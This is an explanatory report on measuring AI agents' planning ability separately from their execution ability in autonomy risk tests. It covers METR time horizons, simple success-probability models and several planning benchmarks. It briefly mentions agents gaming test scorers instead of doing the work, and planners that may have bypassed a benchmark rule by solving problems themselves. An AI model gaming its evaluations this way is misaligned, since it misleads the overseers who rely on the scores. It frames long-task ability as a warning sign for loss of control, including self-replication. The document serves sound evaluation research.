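# Separating planner competence from executor competence in AI autonomy risk assessments

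## What do planner and executor competence mean, and what do autonomy tests measure now?

An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools (such as a command line) and feeds the results back to it. AI developers and outside evaluators test how much agents can do without human help, partly because of the risk of losing control of them. An AI system acting against its operators' wishes would have to complete long, complicated tasks by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives self-replication outside human control as an example of what sufficiently capable systems might do. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote that paper, describes another way to lose control, in which agents take over the work of AI researchers and progress becomes so fast that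 evaluation and supervision break down. Assessors therefore treat ability at long tasks as a warning sign, and many developers have promised to match their safeguards to measurements of specific capabilities.

Most autonomy tests give one agent one task and record whether it succeeds. A long project also requires dividing up the work, assigning the parts and combining the results, and an agent that does the parts well may not be good at this.

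### Building a database from its manual

Suppose someone wants a working database program and has only the manual for an existing one, which spends several hundred pages on the query language, the file format and what should happen after a power cut. Building the program takes a skilled team months, but checking it is fairly easy, since anyone can run queries and compare the answers with the manual.

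Decomposition means dividing the goal into subtasks that others can complete and that together achieve it. A database divides most obviously into a parser that turns the text of a query into a tree, a storage layer that keeps the tables on disk, and an engine between them that works out the answer. Crash recovery is harder to place. A common way to survive a power cut is to write every change to a log before touching the table, and a storage layer that ignores this ordering will need rewriting. A plan that leaves recovery until last, as if it were a separate feature, is therefore bad even if every part is well made, and the fault may not show for weeks.

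Delegation means choosing an executor for a subtask and telling it what it needs to know. For example, the manual has a rule on where empty values go in a sorted list. The executor writing the sorting code needs that rule, and so does the one writing the indexes, the sorted lookup tables that speed up searches. If only one gets it, both pieces can pass their own tests, but the finished database will return rows in a different order depending on whether an index exists.

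Integration means checking the results of the subtasks and joining them into a working whole. In this example, that involves running complete queries through all the parts, noticing the inconsistent order, tracing it to the missing rule and deciding which part to send back. Sometimes the division into subtasks is itself the problem, and decomposition has to start again.

Execution is all the work other than planning, and it takes most of the hours. It includes writing a parser that accepts every kind of statement in the manual, finding out why it fails on nested brackets, and fixing it.

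The planner is the agent or role that divides a goal into subtasks, assigns them, revises the division and joins the results. Many papers call it an "orchestrator". The executor is the agent, tool or person that carries out one assigned subtask, and is often called a "worker" or "subagent". One model can fill both roles, for example by writing itself a to-do list and working through it, or by handing subtasks to fresh copies of itself. Planner competence is how reliably an agent acting as planner gets a working whole from executors of a stated quality. Executor competence is how reliably an agent completes subtasks of a stated size when its instructions are adequate.

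The stated size of the subtask matters because executors plan too. An executor building the storage layer must decide how to arrange data on disk, what to keep in memory and what to build first, whereas one writing a function that reads four bytes and returns a number has almost nothing to plan. The boundary between the roles therefore moves with the size of the subtask, and calling a model a good executor is incomplete without specifying that size, such as single functions or whole components. A model could be excellent at small subtasks and poor at large ones because the large ones are partly planning.

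### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of agent autonomy is the time horizon, the main measure used by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR also aims to find better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

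According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. In the AXRP interview, Rein says METR excludes failed attempts because people fail for many reasons, such as boredom or never having used a particular tool, that have little to do with how hard the task is.

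Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes when the person has to infer the rules from examples alone. Writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a stock-trading simulator takes eight hours.

Next, METR runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on time and the amount of text processed, and a program scores the outcome. Reviewers then look for runs where the agent got its points by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

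The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. It amounts to

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t=h$ the formula gives exactly one half, which is why $h$ is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and still a 20% chance on a ten-hour one. So the horizon is a point on a fairly gentle slope, and agents sometimes finish tasks well beyond it.

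A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Why use length at all? Plenty of benchmarks already track how much expertise a question demands, and models answer very hard science questions while still stumbling over errands. Rein, talking to AXRP, says the aim is to factor expertise out and get at something closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to agency in general. (Rein calls this speculative, and it is.)

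### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do any two hours of somebody's job. The people METR times start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would. In a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to somewhere between 7 and 24 minutes of work by someone who already knew the project. The tasks are also mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program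 can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Ramez Naam, a commentator on technology, thinks the gap is wide enough to make the best-known charts misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work, and gets ratios of 33 and 41. The exact ratios are uncertain because the benchmark horizons were converted from a different capability index, not measured directly by METR. METR's own caveats would still lead one to expect a gap in that direction.

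### The figures in November 2026

In March 2025 the leading models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is dated November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

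METR needed the newer tasks because models had outgrown the old ones. In January it had already enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). METR had published that figure in February, less than a year after the 50-minute one. The increase is just under four doublings, which would have taken more than two years at the old pace, though this comparison is rough because the task sets differ. In January METR estimated that the horizon was doubling every 89 days for models released since 2024. By May it was marking everything above 16 hours as unreliable on that suite.

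The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks affects both the horizons and the trend. When METR changed its task suite in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 with no change in the model, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

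Some doublings of the time horizon may also be bigger steps than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the usual assumption that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty holds up fairly well. Today's leading models passed that range some time ago, so this is a bigger problem for the early part of the trend than for the recent part.

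### What counts as one task

METR requires each task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. Without this rule, anyone could produce an enormous time horizon by stringing small tasks together. METR explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Finding a few facts in ten million words is not a long task either, because many people, or many AI calls in parallel, could each search a part. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

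This rule is sensible for measuring what one agent can do alone, but it means that easily divided work never counts as a long task, however much of it there is. Checking a thousand programs for the same kind of flaw might take a human team a year, but under METR's rule it is a short task. The database work can also be divided, but not trivially, so METR would presumably count it as one task lasting many months. A planner that found a good division would turn it into many tasks of a few hours each, but we can't tell from an agent's horizon whether it could find one.

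Each METR task is an end-to-end test, meaning that the system gets only the goal and the score depends only on the final result. The agent picks an approach, carries it out and checks its own work, so the score reflects planning and execution together. On a pass-or-fail task, an agent that chose a hopeless approach to the trading tool gets the same zero as one that chose the right approach but got a line of code wrong. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. These explanations don't separate planning from execution either, because recovering from a mistake can mean correcting a line of code or abandoning the plan.

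The mixture probably leans toward execution, because the tasks are already separated from any larger project. Kwa and colleagues say that their task suites isolate a unit of work that usually needs much less context than a typical task in the middle of a larger project. The task writers decided where each task begins and ends, wrote the instructions and supplied the files. In the terms used for the database, they did the decomposition and delegation, and the agent received one subtask, as an executor would. Nobody has to fit the result into a larger project afterwards. Rein told AXRP about a colleague who would not call any of the tasks messy, partly because the instructions specify what to do. The only planning left to the agent is within the task, with almost none in a nine-minute bug fix and presumably a good deal in the eight-hour job of speeding up the trading tool.

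## Can one overall score hide a capable planner?

An end-to-end test can fail because the division into subtasks was wrong, because an executor failed at one of them, or because the finished parts did not fit together. A simple model gives each of these a probability:

$$\text{success}=q\times r\times p^{\,n}$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the planner divides the project soundly and tells each executor what it needs to know, $p$ is the chance that an executor completes any one of the $n$ subtasks, and $r$ is the chance that the planner joins the finished parts correctly. Every subtask has to succeed, so the model raises $p$ to the power $n$. This assumes that the subtasks are equally hard and independent.

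The factor $p^n$ shrinks quickly. An executor with $p=0.98$ completes ten subtasks in a row 82% of the time, fifty 36% of the time and two hundred less than 2% of the time. To find the number of subtasks $H$ that it can complete with some chosen chance of success $s$, set $p^H=s$ and take logarithms of both sides:

$$H=\frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula by assuming that accuracy is the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake. With $s=0.5$, an executor that is 98% accurate on each subtask has a horizon of 34 subtasks, and one that is 99% accurate has a horizon of 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so an improvement too small to notice on short tests can matter a lot on long projects.

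Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, applied the same idea to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. The resulting curves fit METR's data about as well as METR's own. They would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do that twice: if it has a 50% chance of getting through one day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through two. On this model the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, somewhat longer than the fifth that Kwa and colleagues measured, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord's hazard rate covers every kind of failure,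 though, including both bad plans and bad code.

### Two models with the same score

Two invented models each attempt a project of 50 subtasks. Model A is the better planner, with $q\times r=0.48$ and $p=0.98$. Model B is the better executor, with $q\times r=0.20$ and $p=0.9973$. Working alone, A succeeds with probability $0.48\times0.98^{50}$ and B with probability $0.20\times0.9973^{50}$, both of which are about 0.175.

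| Chance of completing the project | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| With perfect executors ($p=1$) | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| With a perfect planner ($q=r=1$) | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| With one checked retry per subtask | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Perfect executors nearly triple A's chances but barely help B, while a perfect planner makes B much stronger than A. An assessor who saw only the first row would rate A and B as equals.

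The last row assumes a perfect checker but no other perfect components. The checker tests each result and triggers a second attempt after a failure. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, a subtask fails only when both attempts do, which for A has probability $0.02^2=0.0004$. Then $p$ rises to 0.9996, all fifty subtasks succeed 98% of the time, and A reaches 0.47, almost as much as with perfect executors. A modest change to the scaffold produces this gain without making the model more capable.

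Retrying the whole project is much less effective. If A attempted it twice, it would succeed at least once only 32% of the time, because a single attempt has to get everything right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a model gets two attempts at each of two subproblems and has a 50% chance of solving each one per attempt. The model succeeds 44% of the time if it must solve both in the same attempt, and 56% of the time if it can combine answers from different attempts.

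Real checkers miss things, and some failures repeat. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula for this case. If a subtask fails with probability $e$, the checker catches a share $c$ of failures, and a retry fails with probability $e'$, then the subtask still fails with probability

$$e(1-c)+e\,c\,e'$$

If the checker catches only half of A's failures, A's score rises to 0.29 instead of 0.47. The result is the same if the checker catches every failure but half of the retries fail. Anchan and Sen also lower the catch rate when the checker and the executor share a cause of failure, as two copies of one model might.

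With enough repetition, even an enormous $n$ is manageable. The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and with 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. A model that makes one error in a thousand moves has essentially no chance of finishing. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. They also threw out answers that were badly formatted or suspiciously long. The system finished the puzzle without a single error. If the correct answer competes with one wrong answer, it wins by a lead of $k$ votes with probability

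$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

For $p=0.999$ and $k=3$, that leaves about one error in a billion moves and a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. But Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps themselves and put the overall strategy in every prompt. They describe how to divide a task well automatically as an open question. In the model's terms, they set $q$ to 1 and showed how far $p$ can rise.

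An assessor could tell A from B by testing them on projects of several sizes if $q$ and $r$ stayed the same. At ten subtasks A would score 0.39 and B 0.19, and at a hundred A would score 0.06 and B 0.15. But larger projects are presumably harder to divide and join. In Anchan and Sen's model, each handoff between agents multiplies the chance of success by a number slightly below one. Suppose planning works the same way, and each subtask multiplies $q\times r$ by 0.9854 for A and by 0.9683 for B. These factors give the same 0.48 and 0.20 at fifty subtasks. With execution included, each subtask multiplies the chance of success by 0.9657 for both A and B, so they have equal scores at every project length and the same 50% horizon of about 20 subtasks. Even a complete horizon curve would then not show which one can plan.

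### Where the assumptions fail

The constant failure rate was the first assumption to be challenged. Ord withdrew it in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data suggested that every model's hazard rate falls as a task proceeds. If so, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

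That conclusion may be wrong as well. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and most successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. The average curve therefore flattens with length even if the hazard rate within each task is constant, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve of METR's form with $\beta$ below 1, such as the 0.86 implied by Kwa and colleagues' figures, is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task. Using METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate, but this result depends on further assumptions that METR's data can't settle.

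A more serious difficulty is that $p$ depends on what surrounds the subtask. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. When the task was 24 steps long, the model got every step right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got all 24 right in 573 of 800. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to explain most of the drop. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports a similar effect for unrelated questions. Models that had answered each question correctly three times out of three got some wrong when several were put in one prompt, except on two question sets that needed little reasoning. Accuracy also tends to fall over long runs, partly because a model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found.

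A value of $p$ measured on isolated subtasks is therefore too high for an agent that does everything in one long session. It should be more accurate for executors that each start fresh, so dividing the task has a benefit that the simple model leaves out. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) states that dividing a task helps when the product of the subtask success rates is higher than the success rate on the undivided task.

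Dividing a task can also lower $p$. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model did the same arithmetic under two fixed plans. One plan used only operations that the model had practiced, such as adding six-digit numbers. The other required it to add seven-digit numbers, and the model did worse with that plan than when it answered directly without one. A tester who saw only the final answers might have blamed the executor. The missing sorting rule in the database example, by contrast, leaves $p$ looking fine but makes the whole less likely to work.

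Recovery from mistakes makes the factors even harder to separate. An executor may notice that its instructions make no sense and ask for better ones, which corrects a mistake in how the planner divided the task. A planner can also correct execution errors by testing the parts before joining them. The checked retry is an example, since the planner decides what to check and what to send back. Some of what looks like executor reliability in a finished project may be good supervision by the planner.

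Whether or not the errors are independent, the chance of success equals the chance that the project is divided soundly, times the chance that every subtask then succeeds, times the chance that the parts then join correctly. (Because agents revise their plans, "soundly" has to refer to the final division.) None of these probabilities can be smaller than their product, so the overall score sets a lower limit on planning ability but no upper limit. For example, a model that completes 17.5% of such projects alone must divide at least 17.5% of them soundly, but it might divide nearly all of them soundly.

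The exact numbers are less likely to hold with other executors. A's 0.48 would describe A with one kind of executor, and might change with executors that need fuller instructions or report their failures less clearly. Product models can still predict well if their inputs are measured under realistic conditions. Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, keep a running balance over ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They measured how its accuracy fell as the session grew and how much a handoff reduced success, then predicted the success rate of a chain of agents handling five transactions each. The predictions were within nine percentage points of the observed rate at every ledger length. The division of work was fixed and obvious, so the experiment tested $p$ and the effect of handoffs but provided little evidence about $q$.

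### Failures as missing skills

The formula can also be read without luck, as describing an agent that can always do some types of subtask and never do others. Suppose each task is a collection of subtasks drawn from a very large pool. If the agent can't do a share $f$ of the types, it completes a task made of $n$ different ones with probability $(1-f)^n$. On this reading, some tasks take people longer because they contain more subtasks, so a time horizon measures the share of types the agent can't do. An agent that can't do 2% of them has a 50% horizon of 34 subtasks, as before. The seven-month doubling in time horizons that Kwa and colleagues found would mean that the share of types agents can't do was halving every seven months.

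Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish bad luck from missing skills. Suppose an agent completes half of all 34-subtask tasks. If its failures are bad luck, it should succeed on both of two attempts at a given task 25% of the time. If they come from missing skills, it should do so 50% of the time, because an agent that can do the task once can do it again. METR's data suggest a mixture with a large share of missing skills. Zhao cites an analysis in which a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected from independent runs. GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing record on tasks near its horizon also fits this pattern. Errors on very simple steps look more like luck. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 puzzle moves, and it got none of them wrong both times, although one move in the full solution took 18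 rounds of voting.

This matters a lot for Model A. If its 2% failure rate comes from subtasks it can never do, retrying won't help, and it stays at 0.175 until it gets an executor with different gaps, which might be another model, a software tool or a hired person. An assessor would then have to ask which executors A could realistically obtain, as well as how often it may retry.

Dividing the work may be just another type of subtask in the pool, in which case planning would need no score of its own because the horizon would already include it. Meyerson and colleagues tried something similar in a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the pieces were small enough to solve. They call the results promising, but they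 expect trouble with voting when good proposals don't match exactly. For example, two sound plans for a database could easily have no sentence in common.

However, dividing a project into subtasks differs from the other tasks in the pool. Every long project requires it, whereas a project might never require an agent to write custom graphics-chip code. It also determines which other subtasks the project contains. In the arithmetic experiment, the choice of plan determined whether the model had to add seven-digit numbers. A planner that knows what its executors can't do can often find a plan that avoids those subtasks, which lowers the effective value of $f$ even though no executor has learned anything. A single value of $f$ for each agent can't represent this effect.

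### Does doing the parts include knowing the parts?

An agent might be able to write a parser, a storage layer and a recovery log, but not know that a database needs all three, or that the log has to come before the tables. In general, being able to do every part of a project does not entail knowing what the parts are. If that is right, executors could become almost perfect while $q$ stayed the same, and Model B would realistically describe where progress leads.

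The usual reply is that deciding what to do next is itself a short task. People finish projects that take years by doing a series of short tasks, some of which consist of choosing the next one or rereading what they need for it. A manager can break a project into assignments in an afternoon. An agent that handles other afternoon-long tasks should be able to do this too, and a team of such agents could then complete projects far longer than any member could handle alone. Ajeya Cotra has made a related argument about very long projects.

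Planning does come in short pieces, as the reply says, but that doesn't make it easy. The manager can plan in an afternoon by drawing on knowledge of the project built up over months, which the people METR times don't have. Someone new to the database project would have to read the whole manual before dividing up the work, so by METR's measure the planning might take days.

Errors in short decisions also accumulate. If every subtask begins with a decision about what to do next, a planner that gets 98.54% of those decisions right gets all fifty right only 48% of the time, which is Model A's score. Planning decisions are also harder to check and retry. A test can show within minutes that a parser fails on nested brackets, but a bad plan for crash recovery shows up much later. Spotting that mistake early takes much the same skill as avoiding it.

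Still, the reply is testable. Leading models now have time horizons of half a day or more, so if planning is an ordinary short task, they should already divide a month-long project about as reliably as they do other work that takes an afternoon. Models like B, which almost never fail at a part but usually fail to divide the project, should then be rare.

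## How can planning be tested when the subtasks are done by someone else?

To find out how common models like B are, a tester needs to measure planning ($q\times r$ in the simple model) while keeping execution errors out of the score. The obvious way is to have someone else do the subtasks, using the same executors for every planner. With perfect executors, about 40 projects per model would usually be enough to tell Model A from Model B.

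The choice of executor can greatly affect how often an agent succeeds. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes agents that declare a plan and then carry it out. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, they succeeded 48% of the time with a general-purpose executor and 92% of the time with executors built for each type of plan. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, the gain was smaller, from 36% to 44%. An assessor who attributed the whole ALFWorld score to the planner would have thought its ability had nearly doubled.

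### Choosing the executors

The basic procedure is the same whoever the executors are. The tester sets a goal too large for any one executor, the planner runs the project, and the tester scores the finished result. The tester must also limit the size of each subtask. Otherwise, a planner with a perfect executor could get full marks by passing on the entire goal ("build this database").

A scripted executor is a program that returns a prepared result whenever the planner requests a subtask and supplies the right inputs. This keeps execution constant, so only the planner's choices vary, but the tester has to foresee every reasonable request. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing the task into subtasks in advance. The planner gets a list of the subtasks and is told which ones depend on the results of which others. It then assigns the subtasks to up to 100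 agents and specifies how much of each result to pass on.

A simulator then calculates the quality of the final result without running any agents. The quality of each subtask is the geometric mean of the qualities of its inputs, reduced if an agent had to compress information to fit its memory. If the planner doesn't pass on a result that another agent needs, like the sorting rule in the database example, the simulator halves the quality of that input.

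On projects with 10 subtasks, none of the nine planners omitted more than 0.43 transfers on average. At 100 subtasks, the average ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.7 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini. Some differences appeared only on much larger projects. Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 98% of the necessary results with 500 subtasks but only 44% with 1,000, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still omitted none. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that correlation is based on only six models, and leaving out one of them lowers it to 0.42. *OrchBench* also tests only delegation, since the planner doesn't choose the subtasks or combine the results.

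A planner has more freedom when the test scripts its surroundings instead of the subtasks. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 679 tasks made by working backward from each answer and preparing the tool outputs and evidence a planner would need along the way. Seven executors based on language models worked in this environment. When the researchers also replaced the executors' reports with correct ones, swings in the planner's uncertainty about which executor to call next fell from 3.16 to 0.49 on their fitted measure. When they inserted misleading signals instead, the swings grew to 9.85.

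Unreliable executors make planning harder because the planner has to decide which reports to believe. A test with perfect executors leaves out that judgment. One remedy would be to use dependable executors, plant a few known faults in their work, and count how many the planner catches.

Skilled people are the most flexible executors because they can do subtasks that no script anticipated. METR's method of timing professionals could establish how reliably they complete subtasks of a given length. Their competence is then roughly constant, while the planner can divide the work in any way. But 40 projects of 50 two-hour subtasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, for each planner tested. People also learn a project as they work on it, so every planner would need a fresh team of similar skill.

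Two designs that need fewer resources already exist. In one, every planner chooses executors from the same pool of language models. This keeps the available executors the same for every planner, but doesn't control which ones a planner picks or how often they fail. In the other, programs reliably carry out a limited set of high-level actions, and the planner decides which actions to take and in what order.

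### SwarmBench and its shared pool

The fullest test with a shared pool comes from Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*. It has eight tasks with 50 samples each, 400 in all, grouped by the planning skill that they mainly require:

- For decomposition, the planner has to collect the right files from a simulated website full of near-duplicates, answer questions about more than 24 documents at once, or solve very hard competition math problems (the task called MATH).
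- For delegation, it has to review a research paper from several angles, find the cause of a software failure, or direct a treasure hunt on a hidden map.
- For integration, it has to combine several papers into a survey article or fill in a large table from web searches.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models as planners and hid part of each task's material from them. The planners could not use tools or answer alone, and had to delegate all the work to executors from a pool of six smaller models, each with a short description of its abilities. GPT-5.4 was the best planner on six of the eight tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best on the other two, paper reviews and survey articles. Both models are some way behind today's leaders. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

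| | Average of all eight tasks | MATH | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as planner | 50.49 | 82.97 | 45.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as planner | 43.51 | 60.00 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner | 33.05 | 44.00 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-30b as planner | 25.15 | 69.00 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5-mini working alone | 24.41 | 20.00 | 25.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 working alone | 23.76 | 31.56 | 22.6 |

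The executors are unreliable. No model in the pool scored above 3.19 on software failures or 2.13 on the treasure hunt when working alone. The best planners reached only 10.00 and 10.33, so it is hard to tell whether the plans were bad or the executors couldn't carry them out. Giving every planner the same pool also doesn't hold $p$ constant, since one planner may choose better executors than another or give them smaller subtasks.

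Choosing executors well is part of delegation, but it depends partly on knowing the particular executors available. In a follow-up experiment, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 notes drawn from earlier runs, and its score on software failures rose from 10.00 to 16.42. Across four tasks, notes on what each executor had proved good and bad at were the most valuable. A planner that has already worked with similar models would therefore have an advantage that might disappear with other executors.

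Gao and colleagues also had the pool models vote on answers with no planner. On the web-search task, voting scored 26.66, beating three of the ten planners that used the same pool. For those three, having every executor attempt the whole task would have been better than dividing it. Every shared-pool test would benefit from such a baseline.

A language model read the record of each run and marked decomposition, delegation and integration separately, to show which planning skills were weakest. Integration consistently got the lowest marks, especially for the weaker planners. The marks agreed fairly well with a human annotator's, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80. However, the grader was told to ignore whether the final answer was right and to penalize missing delegation, so a planner could earn marks for looking well organized. Bad work from executors also causes the most trouble during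 integration, because combining six correct reports is much easier than finding two wrong ones among six. The low integration marks may therefore partly reflect the pool of executors.

### Did the planners solve the math problems themselves?

Qwen3-30b had the lowest average of the ten planners but, oddly, came third on MATH, nine points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the other seven tasks, it averaged less than GPT-5-mini working alone. The grader also gave the lowest marks for decomposition on MATH.

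A likely explanation is that planners solved much of the math themselves. The rule against answering alone doesn't stop a planner from working out the solution before it delegates, and Gao and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-30b that reasons at length before acting. They also rate MATH highest for how much of the task the planner can see. A planner that has the solution can put it in the instructions, ask an executor to check it, and submit whatever comes back.

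Claude Haiku 4.5 was both a planner and the best mathematician in the pool, so its results give some idea of how much planning alone adds. It scored 31.56 alone and 44.00 as planner, a gain of about 12 points. Qwen3-30b scored 37 points higher than the best executor did alone, so it probably contributed a good deal of mathematics as well as planning.

Picking the right answer from several executors could account for some of the difference. If the six pool models succeeded independently, at least one would be right on about 75% of the problems. A planner that asked all six and always recognized the correct answer could then score about 75% without solving any problems itself. But models tend to fail on the same problems, and recognizing a correct answer to a competition problem can take much the same skill as finding it.

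The nine-point gap between Qwen3-30b and Sonnet is four or five problems out of 50, so their order could easily change on another set. A larger worry is that the MATH scores may not measure planning skill. The simplest check would be to give each planner the same problems with no executors. If Qwen3-30b still scored about 69, its MATH score would be no evidence of planning skill.

The treasure hunt is much less open to this objection. The planner cannot leave the base and scores only when a helper brings back a chest, so however much it thinks, it can't do the fetching itself. The database project could have a similar safeguard if only executors could write files, although a planner could still dictate the code line by line. Limiting the length of instructions would help, but it would also penalize planners for explaining tasks properly.

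### Dependable high-level actions

The closest existing test with dependable executors comes from computer security. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated company networks for the kind of security exercise that companies run to find weaknesses in their own defenses. A language model planned each exercise by choosing among five high-level actions, and conventional programs carried them out. Other programs kept track of what the model had found.

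With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, this system reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks. When the same model had to issue its own low-level commands, it reached one in only three. Singer and colleagues also tried ten models as planner on a subset of ten networks, and each succeeded in six to nine of them. Some of these were small models that few people would have expected to finish such an exercise alone.

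This result depended on the programs. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 planned and also replaced all of the programs as executor, it failed in all three networks tested. When it replaced only one program, whether it succeeded in all three depended on which program it replaced. Like Model A, the models here were much better at planning than their end-to-end results suggested.

The count of 37 is generous because a network counted as a success if the system reached one target in any of five attempts. A planner with a 30% chance per attempt would pass 83% of the time. The system actually succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks. It reached every target in only nine, partly because the planner sometimes stopped after the first one even though it could have looked up further possibilities. Singer and colleagues trace the three complete failures to a gap in the planner's understanding of networks. None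 of the networks had active defenders, so the planners never had to revise a plan in response to an opponent.

Singer and colleagues ran another experiment that is relevant to how large a subtask should be. They replaced the five high-level actions with 19 smaller ones, similar to those the programs combine into the larger actions. None of the ten models succeeded in any of the ten networks. Poor execution is unlikely to be the main reason, because the smaller actions were also predefined. The planners had to work out many more steps themselves, including steps that the programs had previously supplied.

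The same models can therefore look like competent planners or hopeless ones, depending on the size of the subtasks they delegate. The 37 successes were partly due to Singer and colleagues, who chose five actions that were fairly easy to combine into a workable plan. In the simple model, their programs raised $p$ and reduced $n$, but they probably raised $q$ as well.

### People with ten minutes each

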